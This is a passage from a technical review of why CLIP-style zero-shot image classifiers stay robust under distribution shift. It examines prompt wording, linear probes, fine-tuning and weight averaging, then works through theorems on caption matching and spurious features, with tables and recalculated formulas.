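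Classifiers may struggle with caption-derived labels more because class frequencies are uneven than because the labels are noisy. Sampling all classes equally more than doubled the ImageNet accuracy of Fang and colleagues' YFCC classifier. Feuer and colleagues blamed noisy labels for their classifiers' poor results on YFCC. Retraining those classifiers on random subsets of classes, with the same noisy labels, would show how much of their gap to CLIP-style models comes from uneven class frequencies.

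## Is a text-prompted classifier more robust than a trained one?

The comparisons so far have not varied CLIP's text prompts on their own. CLIP builds its classifier from these prompts, whereas an ordinary classifier learns its class weights from labelled images. In experiments from 2021 and 2022, changing the wording of the prompts barely changed CLIP's effective robustness. Replacing the text-based classifier, which never learned from ImageNet, with one trained on ImageNet labels removed most of that robustness, even though the image encoder stayed the same.

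### Changing the words

Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests on a trained CLIP model, changing only the text. They varied four things:

- the template, which was one of OpenAI's, none at all, or one to ten random words placed around the class name;
- the source of the class names, which was OpenAI's list, WordNet or both;
- the number of templates, from 1 to 80;
- the number of synonyms per class, up to four (such as "microwave" and "microwave oven").

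Prompt wording substantially affected accuracy. Some prompts also raised effective robustness, but Fang and colleagues attribute this entirely to the prompts' lower accuracy, because random guessing also raises it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the baseline trend on a shifted test set is $1.1x - 20$, where $x$ is ImageNet accuracy in %. A model scores 70% on ImageNet and 62% on the shifted set. The trend predicts 57%, so the model's effective robustness is 5 points. If a random 20% of its answers are replaced with guesses, its accuracies fall to 56% and 49.6%, because with 1,000 classes a guess is almost always wrong. The trend then predicts 41.6%, so effective robustness rises to 8 points.

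More generally, if guesses replace a share $p$ of the answers, both accuracies shrink by the factor $1-p$, and effective robustness becomes

$$\rho(p) = 62(1-p) - \big(1.1 \cdot 70(1-p) - 20\big) = 20 - 15(1-p).$$

The more often the model guesses, the more robust it looks. Its shifted accuracy stays at 89% of its ImageNet accuracy, because guesses are equally inaccurate on both test sets. Ordinary models keep a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy as they get weaker. On this trend, they keep 81% when their ImageNet accuracy is 70%, and 74% when it is 56%.

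The effect is also large on a real trend. For ImageNetV2, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, by Andreassen and colleagues, gives the fitted line

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = 0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.4896.$$

An ordinary model with 76.2% on ImageNet should score 64.2% on ImageNetV2, which is zero effective robustness by definition. If it guessed on a fifth of the images, it would score 61.0% and 51.4%, and its effective robustness would be 3.3 points. OpenAI's best CLIP model scores 76.2% and 70.1%, an effective robustness of 5.9. So an ordinary model could get more than half of CLIP's advantage on this measure just by answering some questions at random. (With a logit trend the gain eventually disappears again, since a model that only guesses is at chance on both sets.)

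A prompt therefore improves robustness only if it does better than mixing the original model's predictions with guesses. Fang and colleagues found that changing the prompts had about the same effect as this mixing on most of the shifted test sets. They conclude that prompts are not the source of CLIP's robustness.

This is convincing as a claim about wording, but the test doesn't show whether a text-based classifier is more robust than a trained one. Every variant kept the class names and the same text encoder, and none of the classifiers was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

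Using each dataset's own class names did raise CLIP's average effective robustness, by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. It also raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.3 points. Two of the seven shifted sets that Radford and colleagues used consist of video frames with broader classes than ImageNet's. One of them has a "person" class, for which an ImageNet classifier has to combine its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, while CLIP can use the word "person". This is a real advantage of text, but it comes from matching each dataset's classes more closely and not from recognizing unusual images better.

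### Training a new classifier on the same encoder

Radford and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text-based classifier with a linear probe trained on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, a gain they compare to about three years of progress in the field.

Very little of the gain carried over to the shifted sets. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell on the other four image sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. It hardly changed on the video frames. Over the five image sets, the average went from 73.3% to 71.8%. (These figures use ImageNet's class names for both classifiers. With ObjectNet's own names, the zero-shot classifier would be further ahead there.)

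The probe is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNetV2, but it has almost no effective robustness there. The fitted line predicts a score of 75.8% for a model with 85.4% on ImageNet, and the probe scored 75.9%. Its effective robustness is therefore 0.1 points, down from 5.9 for zero-shot CLIP. Only a small part of this fall is explained by the fact that differences tend to shrink near the top of the accuracy scale. If the probe had kept CLIP's lead over the trend in logits, its effective robustness would still be about 4.6 points.

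Training on fewer labels removes less of the robustness. Radford and colleagues fitted probes on from 1 to 128 images per class. These probes were more robust than ordinary ImageNet models, but the advantage shrank as they were trained on more images and became more accurate. With the full training set, the advantage was mostly gone when averaged over the shifted sets.

The probe trained on 16 images per class is the most useful of these probes. It used the same encoder as the zero-shot classifier and was about as accurate on ImageNet, but it was less robust. Neither guessing nor a difference in ImageNet accuracy can explain that gap. The small number of examples is also an unlikely cause, because training on more examples did not make the probes more robust.

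### Do trained classifiers rely more on misleading cues?

Radford and colleagues asked whether the probe's gain on ImageNet came from spurious correlations, but could not answer confidently. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) provides one piece of evidence. It ranks ImageNet's own images by how strongly they show common but irrelevant cues. Otters, for example, usually appear with water, so a photograph of an otter on land ranks low.

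To compute the ranking, the researchers took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and selected the internal features that contributed most to each class. People then looked at images that strongly activated each feature and marked whether the feature responded to the object or to something else. An image's score is its average activation on the features that respond to something else, relative to other images of its class. The researchers found such features for 357 classes.

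They then compared 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images from each of these classes. All the models did worse when the cues were missing. But zero-shot CLIP models did much better on the low-ranked images than their accuracy on the high-ranked ones would predict. The same CLIP encoders lost a significant part of this advantage when used with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet.

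Both groups of images come from the ImageNet validation set. If the trained classifier had only adapted to the way ImageNet's makers collected photographs, it should have improved on both groups. The result instead suggests that it relies more on cues such as water, as some theoretical work also predicts. This evidence is not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to raw accuracies. As the guessing example shows, a less accurate classifier can look more robust when compared with such a line.

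In a second, more direct experiment, *Spuriosity Rankings* took five existing networks, trained with labels, self-supervision or adversarial examples, and retrained only the final layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. The accuracy gap between high-ranked and low-ranked images shrank by 10 to 20 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. The choice of labelled images can therefore change how much a classifier relies on misleading cues, even when the encoder stays fixed.

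### What happens during fine-tuning?

A linear probe changes only the classifier, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the encoder too. In 2021, Andreassen and colleagues measured how effective robustness changes during fine-tuning. They started with BiT models, large ResNets that Google had trained on JFT, its internal collection of about 300 million labelled images. They fine-tuned these models on ImageNet and tested them after every pass through the data.

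Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Accuracy on both the standard and the shifted images could keep rising during the decline, so a model can lose effective robustness while becoming more useful.

Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage of training. They too passed through a stage of low accuracy, so if low accuracy alone had produced the peak, they should also have shown one.

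The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained only the last layer, when they used different learning rates and loss functions, and when they fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. The peak was higher for models pretrained on larger and more diverse datasets.

Forgetting the original task does not seem to explain the decline in robustness, though fine-tuned networks often do get worse at that task. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. By the time it reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. When they kept mixing ImageNet images into the training, it retained 63% accuracy on ImageNet but was no more robust on CIFAR-10.1. The linear probe on CLIP is further evidence, since its encoder is frozen and cannot forget anything.

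Fine-tuning choices that barely change a model's ImageNet accuracy can greatly change its robustness. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten passes at each of two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted images. Someone who chooses the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy could therefore pick a much less robust model.

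For the largest CLIP model, fine-tuning the whole network lowered average accuracy under distribution shift more than fitting a linear probe did, to 68.6% compared with 72.6%. Wortsman and colleagues note that Kumar and colleagues found the same ordering and proposed fitting the linear classifier first, then fine-tuning the whole network from there.

The more recent *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. It compared seven ways of fine-tuning on six kinds of image, including infographics and quick doodles. Linear probing had the lowest robustness to other kinds of image (61%), and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). These percentages cannot be effective robustness as defined here, so full fine-tuning may simply have produced more accurate models. A probe can also do badly when the new images look very different from those the encoder learned from,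 because it cannot change the encoder's features. Neither result shows that one method is always more robust.

### Averaging the two classifiers

The zero-shot classifier's robustness is easy to recover after fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues average each weight of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$, with the corresponding weight of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

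They call this method WiSE-FT and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the test images. Averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores if only the classifier has changed, but not necessarily if the whole network has. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a network that does no better than chance. Averaging presumably works here because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one and stayed close to it.

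The next table gives accuracies in % for OpenAI's best CLIP model. Wortsman and colleagues retested the model, so some figures differ slightly from those above. They do not report the last column, which is calculated from the ImageNetV2 line.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Shifted average | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
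|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 | +5.8 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 | −0.1 |
| Zero-shot averaged with linear probe | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 | 75.9 | +2.8 |
| Zero-shot averaged with fine-tuned network | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 | +1.8 |

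Averaging the zero-shot model with the fine-tuned network gives higher accuracy than either one alone on all six test sets, including ImageNet. This is a clear improvement for someone choosing a model. But on ImageNetV2 it recovers less than a third of the lost effective robustness, because ImageNet accuracy is now 10 points higher and the trend therefore predicts much higher ImageNetV2 accuracy.

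Averaging helps because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues examined this for the linear probe, which uses the same encoder as the zero-shot classifier. They measured confidence as the gap between a classifier's two highest scores, and found that the probe was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot classifier was more confident on shifted images. When the two disagreed, the zero-shot classifier prevailed more often than the probe on every shifted set except ImageNetV2. Adding their scores therefore tends to favour the classifier that suits the image, even when the image's source is unknown.

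Andreassen and colleagues also found that robust models correctly classify some images that standard models don't. Their standard ImageNet models all misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet images. The best BiT model, stopped partway through fine-tuning, got about 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The researchers looked through the 237 images that the BiT model got right but found no pattern. They suggest that the images that are difficult for robust models differ from those that are difficult for standard ones, perhaps because robust models were trained on more varied data.

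### Is it the text, or the absence of ImageNet training?

A zero-shot classifier differs from a trained one in two ways. It gets its class weights from text, and it has not learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. Linear-probe results cannot separate the effects of these two differences, because the probe changes both at once.

Andreassen and colleagues separated the effect of learning from text from the effect of skipping fine-tuning. They took a BiT model, which had been trained on JFT's labels and never on text, and matched JFT's classes to similar ImageNet classes by hand, so the model could classify ImageNet images with the class weights it already had. Without fine-tuning, it was about 5 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

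Some ImageNet classes have no good counterpart in JFT, which leads to wrong answers on both test sets, much as guessing does. This probably inflates the result only a little. On the ImageNetV2 line, replacing 5% of an ordinary model's answers with guesses adds about 1.1 points of effective robustness, far less than CLIP's 5.9.

Other evidence suggests that keeping the text does not protect a model from the effects of training on ImageNet. The makers of BASIC, a Google model similar to CLIP, fine-tuned it on half of the ImageNet training set with a contrastive loss, which presumably kept the text encoder in use. Wortsman and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model was still less accurate than the zero-shot one on several shifted sets. Averaging the two models improved on the fine-tuned model's mean accuracy on the shifted sets by more than 7 points, and on its ImageNet accuracy by 0.4.

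The models from earlier sections fit the same pattern:

| Did the classifier learn from ImageNet photographs? | Text-prompted classifier | Classifier without text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | CLIP-style models trained on ImageNet-Captions: little or no effective robustness | Linear probe on CLIP: little effective robustness |
| No | CLIP, and CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M: effective robustness | BiT with matched classes, and NoCLIP: similar effective robustness |

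Robustness varies much more between the table's rows than between its columns. Text prompts do not make a model robust if it learned from ImageNet photographs, and a model that did not learn from them can be robust without prompts. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so this is a pattern across several experiments, not a controlled comparison.

The probe results are consistent with Fang and colleagues' claim about prompts because the two experiments changed different things. Fang and colleagues compared different wordings, none of which gave the classifier any labelled ImageNet photographs, while Radford and colleagues added about 1.28 million of them. Text is valuable at test time mainly because it lets people build a classifier without labelled ImageNet photographs. Matching class lists by hand can do the same when suitable labels already exist.

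Fine-tuning on ImageNet may also partly explain an earlier result, which suggested that a large training set was not enough to make a model robust. In 2020, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but Radford and colleagues point out that almost all the models in that comparison had trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The BiT model suggests that training on a large labelled collection can produce robustness that fine-tuning then removes.

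### Is the lost robustness real?

Shi and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet as the reference test set also applies here. Training on ImageNet labels raises accuracy on ImageNet in particular, so effective robustness can fall even if the classifier is no worse on any shifted image.

This accounts for all of the fall on ImageNetV2. Replacing the zero-shot classifier with Radford and colleagues' probe raised the predicted accuracy by 11.6 points and the actual accuracy by 5.8, so the classifier improved, but by less than expected. On the other four image sets, the probe got fewer images right than the zero-shot classifier, so the loss there doesn't depend on the choice of reference set. Fine-tuning the whole network did more harm, lowering accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet-R and 12.3 on ImageNet-A.

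A classifier trained on ImageNet labels therefore seems to learn some things that help on all similar photographs, some that help only on ImageNet, and some that are harmful on sketches, renditions and unusual scenes. The zero-shot classifier lacks all of these. As Radford and colleagues acknowledge, it can still rely on misleading cues from its own training data if those cues also appear in the test images.

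It is imprecise to attribute CLIP's robustness to its image encoder alone, because the probe and the zero-shot classifier receive the same image vectors but differ greatly in robustness. A good encoder is still necessary, since a classifier cannot use information that the vectors lack.

### Adding text to an encoder trained without it

If text is mainly a way to build a classifier, we should be able to add it after training the image encoder. LiT, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, does this. As Fang and colleagues describe it, LiT trains only the text side to match a pre-trained image model, using 4 billion image-caption pairs. The image model doesn't need to have learned from text. Text encoders added later also worked well with the captioning model CapPa and the classifier SuperClass, though both had learned from captions.

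Adding a text encoder can therefore give an image-only model a zero-shot classifier. The comparison still involves language, because the text encoder has to learn from captioned images, and LiT used ten times as many of these as OpenAI used for CLIP. NoCLIP used far less text, only class names found in captions, and was still about as robust as its CLIP-style counterpart.

As with captioning models, researchers could add text encoders to image-only encoders and compare their robustness without using labelled ImageNet photographs. They could also give one image-only encoder both a text-based classifier and a linear classifier trained on labels derived from the captions in the same image-caption pairs. If the two classifiers were equally robust, text prompts would add no robustness beyond what comes from avoiding ImageNet.

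### Where text prompts do badly

A text-prompted classifier is more robust on only some kinds of image. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP recognised only 88.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple method, reached 92.5%, and a linear probe on CLIP's encoder reached 99.2%. The encoder evidently captured the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the text-prompted classifier could not make full use of it.

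CLIP's developers searched its training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of poor generalisation and instead relies on a training set so varied that most test images resemble something in it.

Zero-shot classifiers can have similar trouble with specialised images. Wortsman and colleagues' zero-shot model was less than 30% accurate on two datasets, one of satellite images and one of wildlife images, before fine-tuning. Averaging it with a fine-tuned model still improved accuracy under distribution shift, by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 on the wildlife images, compared with fine-tuning alone. Even a weak zero-shot classifier can therefore make a trained one more robust, but it can't replace training on labels for images like these.

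## In theory, can caption matching avoid misleading features?

A classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs seems to rely more on cues such as the water around an otter than a text-prompted one does. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) offer a mathematical explanation in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They prove that, on two kinds of artificial data, a model trained to match images to detailed captions is less affected by misleading features than one trained on labels. They present this as an argument against Fang and colleagues' view that only the images matter.

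A year later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same mathematics in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* to prove that caption matching can learn misleading features. The two results are compatible because they follow from the same calculation and differ mainly in how strong the misleading feature is.

### Reducing CLIP to a covariance

Xue and colleagues describe each scene by a short list of numerical features $z$, such as how cow-like the animal is and how grassy the ground is. The image and its caption are each a linear transformation of $z$ plus random noise. The two encoders are also linear, with weight matrices $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text.

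The loss is a simplified version of CLIP's. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \big[(s_{ij} - s_{ii}) + (s_{ji} - s_{ii})\big] + \frac{\rho}{2} \lVert W_I^\top W_T \rVert^2.$$

Training raises the similarity of the true pairs, $s_{ii}$, and lowers that of all other pairs. The last term stops the weights from growing without limit. Unlike CLIP's real loss, this one has no exponentials and no temperature, so a caption that is easy to reject counts as much as a confusing one.

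In return, the best weights have a simple formula. Write $M$ for $W_I^\top W_T$ and $S$ for the cross-covariance matrix, which records how strongly each part of the images varies together with each part of their captions. The loss then equals $-\langle M, S\rangle + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert M \rVert^2$, where $\langle M, S\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is smallest when $M = S/\rho$. Apart from noise and a constant factor, the similarity between an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is therefore

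$$\sum_i \sum_j C_{ij}\, z_i z'_j,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance, in the training data, between feature $i$ in images and feature $j$ in captions. If grass and the word "cow" often occur together, grass in a picture raises its similarity to "cow".

In zero-shot classification, the prompt for a class contains the average real-world features of that class. In this model, real cows stand on grass no more often than other animals do, so the prompt for "cow" contains cow features and no grass.

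### A cow on grass

The first dataset has two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each scene has a core feature, which indicates the class everywhere, and a spurious feature, which goes with the class only in the training data:

$$z_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad z_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2).$$

The value $a$ is also 1 or −1. In training it equals $y$ with a probability $p$ close to 1, so nearly all the cows are on grass. In the test data $a$ is random, so half of the examples are misleading ($a \neq y$), like a cow on a beach. The core feature has the larger variance, because cows vary more in shape and colour than grass does.

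The result for supervised learning comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which studies models with more than enough parameters to fit every training example. In this setting, such a model gets at most a third of the misleading examples right, which is worse than guessing. Even if it gets all the others right, its overall accuracy is at most two-thirds.

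Sagawa and colleagues attribute the failure to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. Their theorem allows at most one exception to the spurious pattern in every 2,001 training examples and requires at least 100 exceptions, so the smallest training set has 200,100 examples. If the core variance is 1, about 16% of these, or roughly 32,000, have a core feature on the wrong side of zero. A model that relied on the core feature would have to memorise all of them from their random noise, compared with about 100 for a model that relied on the spurious feature.

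Caption matching does not have to fit every example. If captions mention everything in the image, the similarity between an image and the prompt for class $y'$ is approximately

$$y'\big[(1 + \sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\, z_{\text{core}} + (2p - 1)\, z_{\text{spu}}\big].$$

With a core variance of 1, almost no spurious variance and $p$ close to 1, the two weights are 2 and 1. On a misleading example of class 1, the score is $2 z_{\text{core}} - 1$, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The answer is correct when the score is positive, which happens with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. On a matching example, the score has a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation, so the probability of a correct answer is $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%. Overall accuracy is 81%.

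No classifier could do much better. The spurious feature is useless on the test data, so the best rule uses only the sign of the core feature and is right 84% of the time. Xue and colleagues round this limit up to 85%.

On new data that resembles the training set, supervised learning is more accurate than caption matching (99.4% versus 93.3%). In this example, then, caption matching's advantage under the shift cannot come from higher accuracy in general. Relying less on spurious features lowers accuracy when those features are informative. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for supervised regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data.

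### How much do the captions have to describe?

So far the captions described each animal completely. Xue and colleagues also consider captions that include the individual variation in the core feature only with probability $\pi_{\text{core}}$, and otherwise just name the class. The weight on the core feature then falls from $1 + \sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ to $1 + \pi_{\text{core}}\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$. (Their main theorem squares $\pi_{\text{core}}$, but the proof does not, and the covariance gives the unsquared form.)

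The next table works out the consequences with the same values as before. The caption rows follow from the theorem, but the researchers do not list them as results.

| Training | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Misleading examples right (%) | Matching examples right (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, fitting every example | 1 | over 1.5 | at most 33 | over 99 | at most 67 |
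| Captions that only name the animal | 1 | 1 | 50 | 98 | 74 |
| Captions that describe it half of the time | 1.5 | 1 | 63 | 95 | 79 |
| Captions that always describe it | 2 | 1 | 69 | 93 | 81 |
| Best possible classifier | 1 | 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

If the captions don't describe the animal, the model does no better than guessing on misleading examples. Whether they describe the grass makes no difference, because the prompt doesn't mention grass, so the similarity doesn't depend on that part of the captions.

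The captions in the second row contain no more information than a label, but the model still scores 74%, while supervised learning scores at most 67%. With labels as captions, the simplified loss produces a classifier whose weights are the difference between the average images of the two classes. A classifier built from labels by the same rule would also score 74%, without any text encoder.

At least 17 points of the advantage on misleading examples, from 33% to 50%, therefore come from not having to fit every training example. Only the other 19 points depend on what the captions describe. In this dataset, captions identical to labels improve robustness unless the supervised model uses the same class-average rule, whereas Xue and colleagues write that such captions bring no gain. Supervised learning can also be improved without captions: Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding part of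 the majority group, here the cows on grass, gave low error on the minority, while giving the minority more weight did not.

Xue and colleagues call the mechanism intra-class contrasting, because the loss compares each cow image with the captions of other cows and of other animals. Comparing cows with other cows explains part of the effect, but matching each cow to its own description seems to matter more. If the loss used only wrong captions from the other class, the same calculation would give weights of 3 and 2, and 63% accuracy on misleading examples. That keeps about two-thirds of the gain over captions that only name the animal.

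We can also use the formula to compare better captions with better images. With captions that only name the animal, the weights are 1 and $2p - 1$. If a quarter of the training cows stood somewhere other than on grass, $p$ would be 0.75 and the weights would be 1 and 0.5. The fourth row has the same two-to-one ratio, so the accuracies would be the same too. In this example, describing every cow in full improves accuracy as much as photographing a quarter of them elsewhere. So the theory, though written to show that captions matter, also predicts that more varied images have a large effect.

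### Trees without leaves

The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, uses information about one class that appears in pictures of another. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves. A supervised model may treat green as part of what a tree is. Some pictures labelled "wolf" have bare trees in the background, and a caption might mention those trees even though the label does not.

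Xue and colleagues formalise this with $m$ pairs of classes. Each pair has its own core feature, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its own spurious feature, which is $\alpha$ times as strong. The spurious feature always has the same sign as the core feature in the training data, but its sign is random in the test data. Every image also contains the core and spurious features of all the other pairs in the background, with random signs and at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual strength.

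The random signs are what help. Multiplied by $m$, the covariances give these weights for a class prompt:

$$\text{core: } 1 + (m-1)\beta^2, \qquad \text{spurious: } \alpha.$$

Each additional pair of classes adds more images that show a tree and have text mentioning one, so the core weight grows. The tree is green or bare at random in those images, so these images add nothing to the link between green and "tree".

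If captions mention everything, caption matching classifies every test image correctly when

$$\beta^2 m > \frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta} - 1 + \beta^2.$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the values that the researchers use to illustrate the supervised bound, the right-hand side is $200 - 1 + 0.11 = 199.11$. Dividing by $\beta^2 = 1/9$ gives 1,792, so the theorem requires more than 1,792 pairs, or 3,584 classes. Choosing correctly between the two classes of a pair would require only about half as many. The rest are needed because background features can favour one of the other classes.

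With these values, supervised learning scores at most 55% (rounded up to 60% in the paper), however many classes there are. But the guarantee of 100% for caption matching requires over three times as many classes as ImageNet has. With 500 pairs and $\beta$ still at 1/3, the condition holds only for $\alpha$ up to about 5.3. At that strength, the bound for supervised learning is about 90%, so caption matching has a guaranteed advantage of only about 10 points. Supervised learning might do much worse than its bound, but the theorem does not prove this.

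The background objects also have to appear in the captions. If captions always mention the feature that defines the class and mention each other feature with probability $\pi$, caption matching needs

$$\pi > \frac{(1+\beta)\alpha^2 - 1 + \beta}{(1-\beta)\beta^2(m-1)}.$$

Accuracy is 100% above this threshold and at most 50% below it. The jump is abrupt because the features in this dataset have fixed sizes, while real features vary in size. For $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the threshold is $1791/(m-1)$, so captions must mention a background feature 90% of the time with 2,000 pairs of classes, but only 36% of the time with 5,000.

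A caption such as "a wolf under a tree" would be enough, without mentioning that the tree is bare, because the picture already shows that the leaves are missing. The prompt for "tree" contains only the core feature, so the similarity depends on whether the text mentions a tree. Captions that give only the class name never reach the threshold, and in this second dataset they bring no gain over ordinary labels.

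### Why the classifier has to come from text

Both theorems concern zero-shot classifiers. Xue and colleagues argue that fitting a linear classifier to the same image vectors with labels, which is supervised learning, brings back the preference for the spurious feature. This agrees with Radford and colleagues' finding that probes on CLIP's encoder are less robust than its zero-shot classifier.

The argument also covers image-only training methods such as SimCLR. These methods compare individual images, so in this linear model they preserve core and spurious features much as caption matching does. But they then need a classifier trained on labels, unless someone adds a text encoder afterwards.

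Supervised contrastive learning does worse because it damages the image vectors themselves. Xue and colleagues prove that, in the second dataset, it merges each core feature with its spurious partner into one number. Apart from a constant factor, that number is the core value plus $\alpha^2$ times the sign of the spurious feature. With $\alpha = 10$, one class of a pair has the value 101 on matching examples and −99 on misleading ones, and the other class has −101 and 99. No single cut-off separates 101 and −99 from −101 and 99, so a linear classifier can get at most 75% of the test images right. One trained on the labels gets 50%.

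These results imply that robustness requires a text-based classifier, but the evidence from real models does not support so strong a claim. The BiT model with matched classes was about as robust as CLIP on ImageNetV2, even though its class weights came from labels. The theory assumes that the labelled images contain a nearly perfect spurious correlation, but BiT was trained on JFT, which may be too varied to contain one.

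### The opposing theorem

Wang and colleagues take the cow-on-grass dataset and let the spurious feature have a different average strength, $\mu$, where Xue and colleagues had fixed it at 1. A background that fills most of the picture, for example, might have a large $\mu$. They prove that caption matching gets at least about half of the misleading examples wrong if the spurious correlation is nearly perfect and

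$$\mu \geq \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 + 2}{2}.$$

With a core variance of 1, the spurious feature must be at least 1.5 times as strong as the core feature. The theorem has the same form of loss, the same linear encoders and almost the same assumptions as the earlier one:

| Assumption | Xue and colleagues, first dataset | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What captions mention | Everything, including individual variation | The same |
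| Relative variance | Core feature varies more | The same |
| Noise in images and captions | Must stay below a limit that grows slowly with the number of examples | Random noise, with no separate limit in the theorem |
| What the prompt contains | Core feature only | The same |
| Strength of the spurious feature | Equal to the core feature | At least 1.5 times the core feature, if the core variance is 1 |
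| Supervised learning for comparison | Accuracy bound | None in the theorem |

The disagreement is therefore not about whether captions are rich enough, and neither the noise nor the prompt explains it. It comes from the strength of the spurious feature, which counts twice. A stronger feature has a larger covariance with the word "cow", and it also has a larger value in the test image. When the spurious correlation is nearly perfect and the spurious variance is small, the chance of classifying a misleading example correctly is

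$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 - \mu^2}{(1 + \sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,\sigma_{\text{core}}}\right).$$

This is a recalculation from the definitions. The published formula has $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 + 2 - 2\mu$ on top, which seems to leave out a factor of $\mu$ in two places. The main conclusion survives, because whenever the published condition holds, the recalculated accuracy is also at or below 50%. With a core variance of 1, the two versions compare as follows:

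| Strength of the spurious feature, $\mu$ | Misleading examples right, recalculated (%) | Misleading examples right, published formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 16 | 31 |

The first row is Xue and colleagues' result. Success turns to failure at a background strength of about 1.4, so in this dataset a moderately stronger background reverses the conclusion.

Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that the theory shows CLIP's objective "cannot offer additional robustness". The theorem shows only that caption matching can fail, not that supervised learning would do any better. When the spurious feature has a strength of 1.5, caption matching still gets 45% of the misleading examples right. Supervised learning got at most 33% when the feature was weaker, and strengthening the feature would presumably not help it.

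In the second dataset, the spurious feature was ten times as strong as the core feature, but caption matching still succeeded when the two appeared separately in enough other classes. With a single pair of classes it would have failed, as in Wang and colleagues' theorem. Together, the theorems suggest that the loss helps when the misleading feature is weak, or when other images and their captions show that it is separate from the object. They do not establish how strong real backgrounds are, since nobody can read $\mu$ or $\alpha$ directly from a photograph.

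Both theorems assume that the prompt's vector is the class's true average, with no trace of the spurious feature. But a real text encoder learned the word "cow" from captions of cows on grass, so its vector for "a photo of a cow" may also partly represent grass. If the prompt instead contained the average features of the training data, the weights in the first dataset would be 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, and accuracy on misleading examples would fall from 69% to 63%.

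### Do the theorems contradict the ImageNet-Captions result?

Xue and colleagues say they show "provably" that diverse images are not the only reason for CLIP's robustness. They prove that the loss and the captions can matter, but only for linear encoders trained on artificial data. This proof cannot refute Fang and colleagues' experiments on what made models trained on real photographs robust. However, both teams of theorists also ran experiments that they take to support their theorems.

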